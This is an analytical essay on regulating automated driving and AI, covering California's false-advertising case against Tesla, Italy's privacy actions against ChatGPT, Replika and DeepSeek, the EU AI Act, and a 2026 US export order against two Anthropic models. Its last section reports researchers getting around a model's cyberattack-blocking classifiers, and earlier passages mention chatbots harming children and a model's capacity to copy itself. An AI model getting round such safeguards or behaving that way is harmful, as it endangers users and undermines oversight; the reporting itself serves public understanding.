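Other parts of the state government have moved closer to what San Francisco asked for. In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let police cite companies for moving violations and let local officials keep driverless cars out of emergency areas, as Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*. From 2028, a new state law will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law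 2028* (2026). Thirty minutes is a long delay in an emergency, but the law at least penalizes blocking streets, a problem the CPUC left out of its permits.

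## Driver assistance: California's case against Tesla's product names

Most Teslas in California need neither of the state's robotaxi permits, because their software requires a human driver to watch the road. Tesla could therefore sell that software without the DMV's approval. But Tesla needs DMV licences to make and sell cars in the state, and licence holders must not advertise misleadingly. The DMV used that rule to challenge the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

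### A rule about prices and rebates

Section 11713(a) of California's Vehicle Code bars licence holders from making public statements that they know, or should know with reasonable care, to be "untrue or misleading", according to the text on Public.Law. In one routine use, a California DMV notice to the trade applied it to advertised prices that assumed savings the buyer might receive only later.

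The DMV applies the rule to driving software by comparing what the company claims with what the car can do, so an accurate advertisement for a dangerous system would not break the rule.

Carmakers take the rule seriously because the DMV can seek to suspend or revoke their licences. That could stop a company from selling any new car in California, even to buyers who don't want the software.

In 2022 the state legislature added a rule specifically about driver assistance. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* bars carmakers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself. Sellers must also give buyers a notice describing what the feature can and cannot do. The legislature has thus deliberately given California control over these names, but that control does not include a test of how well supervised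 software drives.

### The accusation and the defence

Two campaign groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019), had been asking regulators to act on Tesla's marketing since 2018. In their 2019 letter to the DMV, they blamed that marketing for three deaths. The DMV opened its investigation in May 2021 and filed two complaints in July 2022.

The complaints objected to the product names and to passages on Tesla's website (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features*, 2022). In one passage, Tesla promised that owners would only need to "get in and tell your car where to go". In another, it described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". No Tesla on sale could do this. The website also said that drivers had to supervise the features, but the DMV argued that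 this disclaimer contradicted the main claim and did not remedy it.

The DMV could have asked for Tesla's licences to be revoked and its customers to be compensated. By the July 2025 hearing, it wanted a 30-day suspension, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025).

Tesla's first defence was that the DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 without objecting. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) quotes the company as saying it had relied on the agency's "implicit approval". Tesla had a fair point about the delay, although the DMV's silence did not make the company's claims true. By the time the agency acted, hundreds of thousands of people had bought cars marketed with those names.

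Tesla also objected on constitutional grounds, saying that the advertising rules restricted truthful speech and that it was entitled to a jury. The DMV replied that it could not disregard a law unless a court had found it unconstitutional, as Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* explains.

Tesla pointed to its warnings and called "self-driving" an "aspirational" term, according to WardsAuto. This argument is weakened by the fact that customers were paying thousands of dollars for the product at the time. A survey by a polling expert Tesla hired also did little to help its case. It found that the names had at least partly confused roughly a third of buyers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

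### The judge's findings and the DMV's decision

The administrative law judge sided with the DMV in November 2025, finding that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the agency permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, told reporters that the agency wanted to give the company "one more chance" and that Tesla was very important to the state (Mui and Nieves, 2025, *California DMV gives Tesla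 more time after judge calls for suspending sales*).

Gordon's leniency is understandable, because a month without sales would have hurt employees and customers as well as the people who wrote the advertisements. But the leniency also shows the weakness of a penalty this large, which regulators will hesitate to use against a major employer.

The DMV announced on 17 February 2026, four years and nine months after the investigation began, that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had rewritten much of its driving software in that time, but the case still concerned the wording of advertisements from 2021.

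Tesla kept the words "Full Self-Driving", even though the judge had been harsher about them. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted the addition as enough.

### The lawsuits that followed

Tesla complied with the DMV's order but, at almost the same time, filed a complaint dated 13 February 2026 asking the Los Angeles County Superior Court to overturn it. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV had no evidence of actual confusion among Californians, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing the warnings. The case appears to be pending. Although its licences are safe, Tesla has good reason to continue, because lawyers for crash victims can cite an official finding of false advertising. If Tesla won, it might try to bring back the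 old names, but the 2022 law would still be an obstacle.

In a separate case, buyers say Tesla misled them into paying for software that does not work as promised. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of them sue together. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before the purchase. They did not decide whether Tesla's claims were false. The buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

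The ruling illustrates an advantage of the DMV's route. The DMV had to show that Tesla's statements were misleading, but not which customer had read which web page.

### What changed in the cars

The DMV's order concerned only wording and did not require Tesla to change how the software steers and brakes, how it checks that the driver is paying attention, or when it switches itself off.

Tesla's one change to the product came in January 2026, when it discontinued Autopilot as a standalone feature in the United States and Canada (Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing*, 2026). New cars still came with cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead, but their owners had to subscribe to Full Self-Driving for $99 a month to get automatic steering. This changed which software new owners could use without changing how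 either system drove. It may have moved some drivers from a simpler system to a more capable one that is easier to trust too much.

The main official change to driver monitoring came from NHTSA. In December 2023, after the agency investigated Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver's attention. NHTSA opened another investigation four months later because it doubted the update had done enough.

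Driver monitoring can also weaken. In early December 2025, less than two weeks before the DMV's decision, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel was still illegal in California, but an order about advertising did not prevent Tesla from relaxing the software's response to texting.

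Tesla gave up more of the name in Europe, where it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in October 2026, after Germany had called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla made the change to help secure approval for the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). European authorities had more leverage than the DMV because they could withhold permission for the software, so Tesla had to settle the name before it could offer the system to customers there.

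### What names do to drivers

The best-known evidence on names comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group. In 2019 it asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that all needed constant supervision. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) lists them as Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. The researchers told drivers each system's name but not its brand or what it did.

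When asked about Autopilot, 48 per cent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For every other name, the share was 33 per cent or less. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the other names. Even if only 400 drivers answered about each name, a gap of 15 percentage points would be more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

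But the survey could not fully separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from the product's reputation. Many respondents had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, and perhaps seen videos of people misusing it, while few would have known Driving Assistant Plus. The survey also measured people's beliefs about a name rather than their behavior in a car.

In 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety tested two invented names for the same system so that reputation would not affect the results. Some of the 90 participants received a briefing on "AutonoDrive" that stressed the system's abilities, while the rest received one on "DriveAssist" that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group expected the system to do more and thought drivers would be more comfortable doing other things while using it. Because the briefings differed along with the names, the experiment cannot separate the effect of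 the name from that of the rest of the marketing message.

Evidence from owners of these systems is less favourable to the DMV's theory. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, 53 per cent of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPilot Assist users. Super Cruise does not sound more autonomous than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. The name probably matters most before someone has used the system, and the car's behaviour is likely to matter more after months of uneventful driving.

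### Are labels a substitute for testing?

Many of the dangers in driving software would remain even if it had a better name. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million Teslas, after linking it to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The agency was concerned about cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. Someone has to find such faults through testing or crash investigations, and the company has to fix them.

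Defenders of labelling cases reply that a supervised system consists of the software and the driver together, so a driver who trusts it too much is a safety fault in its own right. Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100 of them. The car would then crash about once every 500,000 miles. If the driver looks away a tenth of the time and catches nothing then, the share of missed mistakes rises from 1 per cent to 10.9 per cent, and the car crashes about once every 46,000 miles. Tesla would have to make the software almost eleven times as reliable to offset that inattention.

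NHTSA's crash investigation supports this view. When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected from Autopilot and what the system could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role, and said the name could encourage people to trust the automation too much. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death in a 2019 crash. The driver, who had bent down to look for a dropped phone while using Autopilot, testified to having trusted the technology too much. The judgment against Tesla was $243 million.

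The reply is right about the hazard, but renaming is not necessarily the best remedy. A camera that detects when drivers look away, and software that slows the car if they ignore the warnings, act directly on attention long after the purchase. The DMV's case probably helped new buyers form more accurate expectations, which is worthwhile given how little it cost Tesla. Nobody has shown that it reduced crashes, and the simultaneous changes to Tesla's products and software would make such an effect hard to isolate.

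The DMV could also have asked for better evidence about the label it accepted. The IIHS survey needed only a list of names and a sample of drivers. A similar survey could test whether people understand "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" correctly, and the agency wouldn't need to inspect any code.

### Labels in China and Italy

China combined limits on advertising with controls on the software. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province seconds after its driver-assistance system warned the driver, and three people died. The following month the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and told them not to exaggerate what such systems could do. Reuters reported that the ministry barred terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements. The ministry also told companies to test their systems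 properly and to stop releasing improvements through remote software updates without approval. In September it proposed a mandatory standard with performance tests and requirements for monitoring drivers. The ministry could make these demands together because it already approves car models before sale, whereas the DMV was enforcing an advertising rule. China's approach is more complete, though requiring prior approval could delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault.

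In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, opened a consumer protection case against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for allegedly failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. A different Italian agency dealt with DeepSeek's handling of personal data. The AGCM closed its case in January 2026 without finding a violation, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings, including in Italian. DeepSeek also committed to work on reducing false outputs, but the AGCM did not set a maximum error rate. The warnings may stop some people from relying on the chatbot for medical or legal advice. They are less useful to people who already know that it makes mistakes, because a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

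## Chatbots: Italy's data protection authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante Privacy), dealt with DeepSeek's handling of personal data. In March 2023 it had already become the first regulator in western Europe to act against ChatGPT, and OpenAI shut Italian users out for four weeks.

### Why a chatbot falls under privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. The company needs a lawful basis for each use. Three of the six possible bases matter most for chatbots: the person's consent, a contract with the person, and a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's interests do not outweigh. The company must also explain what it does with the data, take reasonable steps to keep it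 accurate, and take particular care with children.

A chatbot's developer uses personal data at two stages. It first trains the model on huge amounts of text, which mentions many people who have never used the product. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99 per cent of this training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Once the chatbot is released, users type in details about themselves and others, and the developer may train later models on those conversations.

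The Garante's jurisdiction over chatbots is accidental, because it comes from the personal data in the text rather than from what the model can do. The GDPR does not require premarket approval, but Article 58 lets an authority order a company to immediately stop processing personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so such an order can take the whole product offline. It can also bind a company with no office in the EU if the company offers its service to people there.

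### The order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day.

The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry that went well beyond it. As Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts, the authority had four main concerns:

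- OpenAI seemed to have no lawful basis for training its models on personal data.
- It had not properly informed the people whose data it collected.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13, so children could receive answers unsuitable for their age.

On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

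The president had signed the order alone under an emergency procedure, and the other commissioners ratified it on 8 April. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), objected that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent for the commissioners to meet first. This criticism was reasonable, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug and the other problems dated from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. But ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March, and each month of delay would have brought in more people, including children.

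### What OpenAI changed

The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met a first set of conditions by 30 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out these conditions. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy that day.

| Issue | What the Garante required | What OpenAI did |
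|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Stop relying on a contract to justify training on users' data | Chose legitimate interest |
| Information | Explain training to users and non-users | Published a new notice and linked to it before sign-up |
| Objections | Let people refuse the use of their data for training | Added online forms |
| Accuracy | Let people correct false output about themselves or, if that was impossible, erase their data | Accepted requests, but was still researching how to make corrections |
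| Children | Ask users' ages and exclude minors | Blocked those who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed |

Most of these changes concerned notices, forms and the sign-up page. They made it easier for people to exercise their rights, although some rights were still awkward to use. ThePrint reported that the new objection form asked for evidence of the data processing, including the relevant prompts, so even people who did not want to use ChatGPT might first have to ask it about themselves.

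The accuracy condition came closest to regulating the model's behaviour. OpenAI later told the Garante that it corrected false statements about people where it could, for example through further training, and otherwise kept the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers. These measures can protect someone from a false accusation only after the person has discovered it and complained.

A child could get past the first age check by typing a false date of birth. The Garante had also demanded a stronger system by the end of September, so OpenAI hired Yoti, an age-checking company, for users in Italy. One of Yoti's methods estimated age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. This is much better than trusting a typed date, but if the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, the system would judge about a third of children who had just turned 12 to be 13 or older.

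### What the block did to programmers

The block gave economists an unusual chance to see what happens when a country suddenly loses a popular AI tool. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared how the hourly number of software releases changed after the block among programmers in Italy and in other European countries. The two groups had followed very similar patterns before the block.

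Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50 per cent on the first two business days after the block, 3 and 4 April, and then recovered. To study how people got around the block, they used data on Google searches and on traffic over Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had resembled it before the block. Use of circumvention tools rose significantly in Italy relative to this mix, which may explain why output recovered so quickly.

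The 50 per cent figure is doubtful. Even if half of the Italian programmers had relied on ChatGPT, everyone in that half would have had to stop publishing releases to cut the total by 50 per cent. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available. Releases are also infrequent, so a two-day count can vary widely.

Later research found smaller or more mixed effects. Kreitmeir and Raschky's follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), measured the quality as well as the quantity of code from more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the block, but noted that people who evaded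 the block would make the measured effect look smaller. The block probably disrupted some programmers' work for a few days, but the evidence does not support a lasting loss.

The rise in circumvention also matters for child protection, because a teenager can avoid an age check that applies only in Italy by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country.

### The fine and the court

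The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 per cent of the company's 2023 revenue. The fine included €9 million for failings over lawful basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 for not reporting the March 2023 bug to the Garante. OpenAI had reported the bug to Ireland's regulator instead.

The remaining €5.68 million was for an inadequate publicity campaign. The Garante had told OpenAI to inform the Italian public about training through television, radio, newspapers and the internet, and to agree the content with it in advance. OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer in one newspaper and bought space in two, without the Garante's agreement. This penalty was almost 18 times the one for failing to report the bug. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

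The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any lawful basis for training on personal data before it began, because its earliest draft assessment dated from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch. The Garante did not rule that OpenAI could never train on personal data without consent.

The Garante sent one part of the case, the complaint about false output, to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) without deciding it. It considered the false output a continuing problem, and the DPC had by then taken over as OpenAI's main regulator.

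The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU office in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border processing. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante formally brought its charges.

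The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, but the judge disagreed. Citing a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. Otherwise, a court would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it could decide who had the power to investigate. The judge did not rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so the ruling did not clear the company of the violations.

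*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, called the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warned of an enforcement gap around product launches. A company could release a chatbot in Europe with no office there, wait for an investigation, and then move the case to another country's regulator by opening an office in that country. The new regulator can in principle take up the same violations, but it has to start from another authority's file, and PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the DPC of slow enforcement.

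The judgment did not annul the 2023 orders that had changed ChatGPT. Most of what the Garante achieved came from the block, which took effect at once, while the fine came 19 months later and was overturned. The Garante now has less power over OpenAI than it had in 2023. It can act alone for up to three months in an emergency, but otherwise it generally has to work through Ireland's data protection authority.

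### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used its emergency power on a chatbot eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. Replika, made by the American company Luka, offers users a virtual friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because the app could harm children and emotionally vulnerable people. Users had to give little more than a name, an email address and a gender to sign up, and the app could send sexual messages to a user who had said they were a child.

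In this case the chatbot's behaviour was a large part of the authority's concern, although its legal grounds were about data. Luka restricted erotic conversations that same month, but the timing alone does not prove that the order caused this. In 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million and found that its newer age checks still had flaws.

DeepSeek's case was about jurisdiction as much as privacy. When the Garante asked in January 2025 what data the Chinese company collected and where it stored them, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model weights, and the order, which covered only the company's own processing, could not stop others from downloading the model and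 running it elsewhere.

### Ireland's quieter delays

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has held back AI products and training without ordering a block like Italy's. Google, Meta and X all have their European headquarters in Dublin, so they had strong reasons to settle the DPC's objections before going ahead.

Google had planned to launch Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in the EU in June 2023. It postponed the launch after the DPC said it had not received enough information about how Google would protect personal data. Google launched Bard in July with more privacy controls and agreed to report back to the DPC after three months.

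Meta AI was delayed for longer. In June 2024, at the DPC's request, Meta paused a plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. The company said that without the data it could offer only a second-rate assistant, and it postponed the European launch. Meta AI launched in Europe in March 2025, without training on European users' posts. The DPC allowed that training to begin two months later, after Meta had improved its notices and made it easier for users to object.

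In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent in September, and Grok remained available.

These interventions gave people more control over their posts but did little to limit what the chatbots could produce. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok create sexualised images of real women and children without their consent, and the DPC opened an inquiry in February. The GDPR applies to this abuse because a fake image of a real person can count as personal data, but the DPC's earlier work on training data had not prevented it.

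### What a privacy regulator can and cannot see

The Garante's best contribution to safety was to insist on age checks when chatbot companies had done little about them. It recognised the risk to children within months of ChatGPT's launch, and even earlier with Replika. But an age check doesn't control what the chatbot tells the users it admits. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Under the rules OpenAI adopted for Italy, a 16-year-old could use ChatGPT after confirming that a parent had agreed. Preventing the kind of harm the parents described would require testing how the model responds to a distressed teenager over weeks of conversation.

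OpenAI defended its child protections to the Garante partly by citing the system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It told the authority that outside experts had tested its models for harmful output. The system card also discussed whether GPT-4 could help people make weapons and whether it could copy itself and gather resources on its own, but the Garante's charges did not concern those risks.

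The GDPR requires companies to assess risks to people's "rights and freedoms" before high-risk processing, but only risks that come from the processing of personal data. A data protection lawyer might argue that this duty extends to dangerous model abilities, but a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill people whose data it has never processed. The Garante also has no laboratory for testing such abilities, and its main expertise is privacy, so it would be an odd place to build one.

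### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives other bodies the safety mandate that the Garante lacks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the leading chatbots' models exceed. The developer of such a model must reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists the main risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

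The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. However, developers do not need the office's approval before release.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses, including exploiting children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause serious harm |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
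| August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; duty to tell people they are talking to a machine |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

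The last two dates reflect a postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026. Most of the high-risk rules had been due that August.

National authorities supervise most AI applications. In September 2025, Italy gave the main roles to its cybersecurity and digital agencies rather than the Garante. When one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does, the AI Office supervises both under the Act. Data protection authorities keep all their GDPR powers, so OpenAI now answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT's dangerous capabilities and to Ireland's data protection authority for its use of personal data. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI, which would weaken one of the Garante's original objections to ChatGPT.

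The new arrangement covers companion chatbots less fully. Their models may be too small to count as a systemic risk, and companionship is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Privacy law therefore remains one of the main ways to protect children who use them. In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on the maker of Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the authority had found problems with the company's safeguards for minors, age checks and privacy notice.

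## Frontier models: the US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export law to make two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable everywhere. The order reached further than the Italian data protection authority's action, which made one chatbot unavailable in Italy. Both models came from Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude chatbot. They were frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that were among the most capable at the time.

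The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is used to dealing with items such as advanced computer chips. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and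 answers that look like help with a cyberattack.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that officials had told Anthropic its release would be the first test of the new arrangement. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

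On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so officials had some reason to take the warning seriously.

On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m.

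Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

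After reading the letter, Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick back. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a US official, that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is accurate, Commerce used a power over foreigners' access to remove a product from Americans as well. This worked only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. A company that checked its customers' passports could have kept selling to Americans, including any criminals who knew about the bypass.

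### "Recklessness" or a misunderstanding

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the controls on itself through its "recklessness" in responding to the problem. By the official's account, the company knew the release was a test case, dismissed the first warnings and did not take the request for a fix seriously. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration acted reluctantly. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

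Officials also had an earlier reason to distrust Anthropic. The White House says it first threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks before, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* linked the June order to similar fears. It was unclear which organisation had access or how the White House found out.

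Anthropic disputes most of this. Sources close to the company say its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. They also say Anthropic had cut off the foreign organisation, a global telecoms company, without needing a threat. In its statement of 12 June, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

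These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Amodei may have refused to withdraw the model but been willing to work on the flaw. Officials would call that a refusal, though the company would not. Both sides agree that Amodei thought the bypass was narrow, and Fable 5 was still on sale when the letter arrived.

The ninety-minute deadline is hard to reconcile with a request for a technical fix. Anthropic could switch the model off in that time, but not repair it and test the result. Anthropic and government testers later spent more than two weeks on a repair that officials would accept. The administration may have been right to want the model offline while engineers investigated, but that amounts to a recall, and Anthropic needed to know what evidence justified one.

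Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Sacks said Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. But another official, quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. A better classifier would fix the bypass but would not meet that official's condition.

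Some critics suspected that a grudge lay behind the export order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, refused contract terms allowing "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The White House said the disputes were unrelated, and its treatment of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, gives that denial some support. Within two weeks it had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, though it started with a request rather than a formal order.

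### From the shutdown to the return

Talks began immediately, and on Saturday 13 June Lutnick and national cyber director Sean Cairncross held calls with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and public policy head Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's engineers travelled to Washington that weekend, and the company arranged for three senior technical staff to meet the Commerce Department on Monday.

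The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, and the National Security Agency examined Anthropic's changes. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that the two agencies found the changes inadequate and asked for more.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions to answer by 26 June. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether other models had the same capability, what technical evidence supported the order, and what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted.

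On that date Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes its statement that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners, and the exemption extended to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter mentioned no change for Fable 5.

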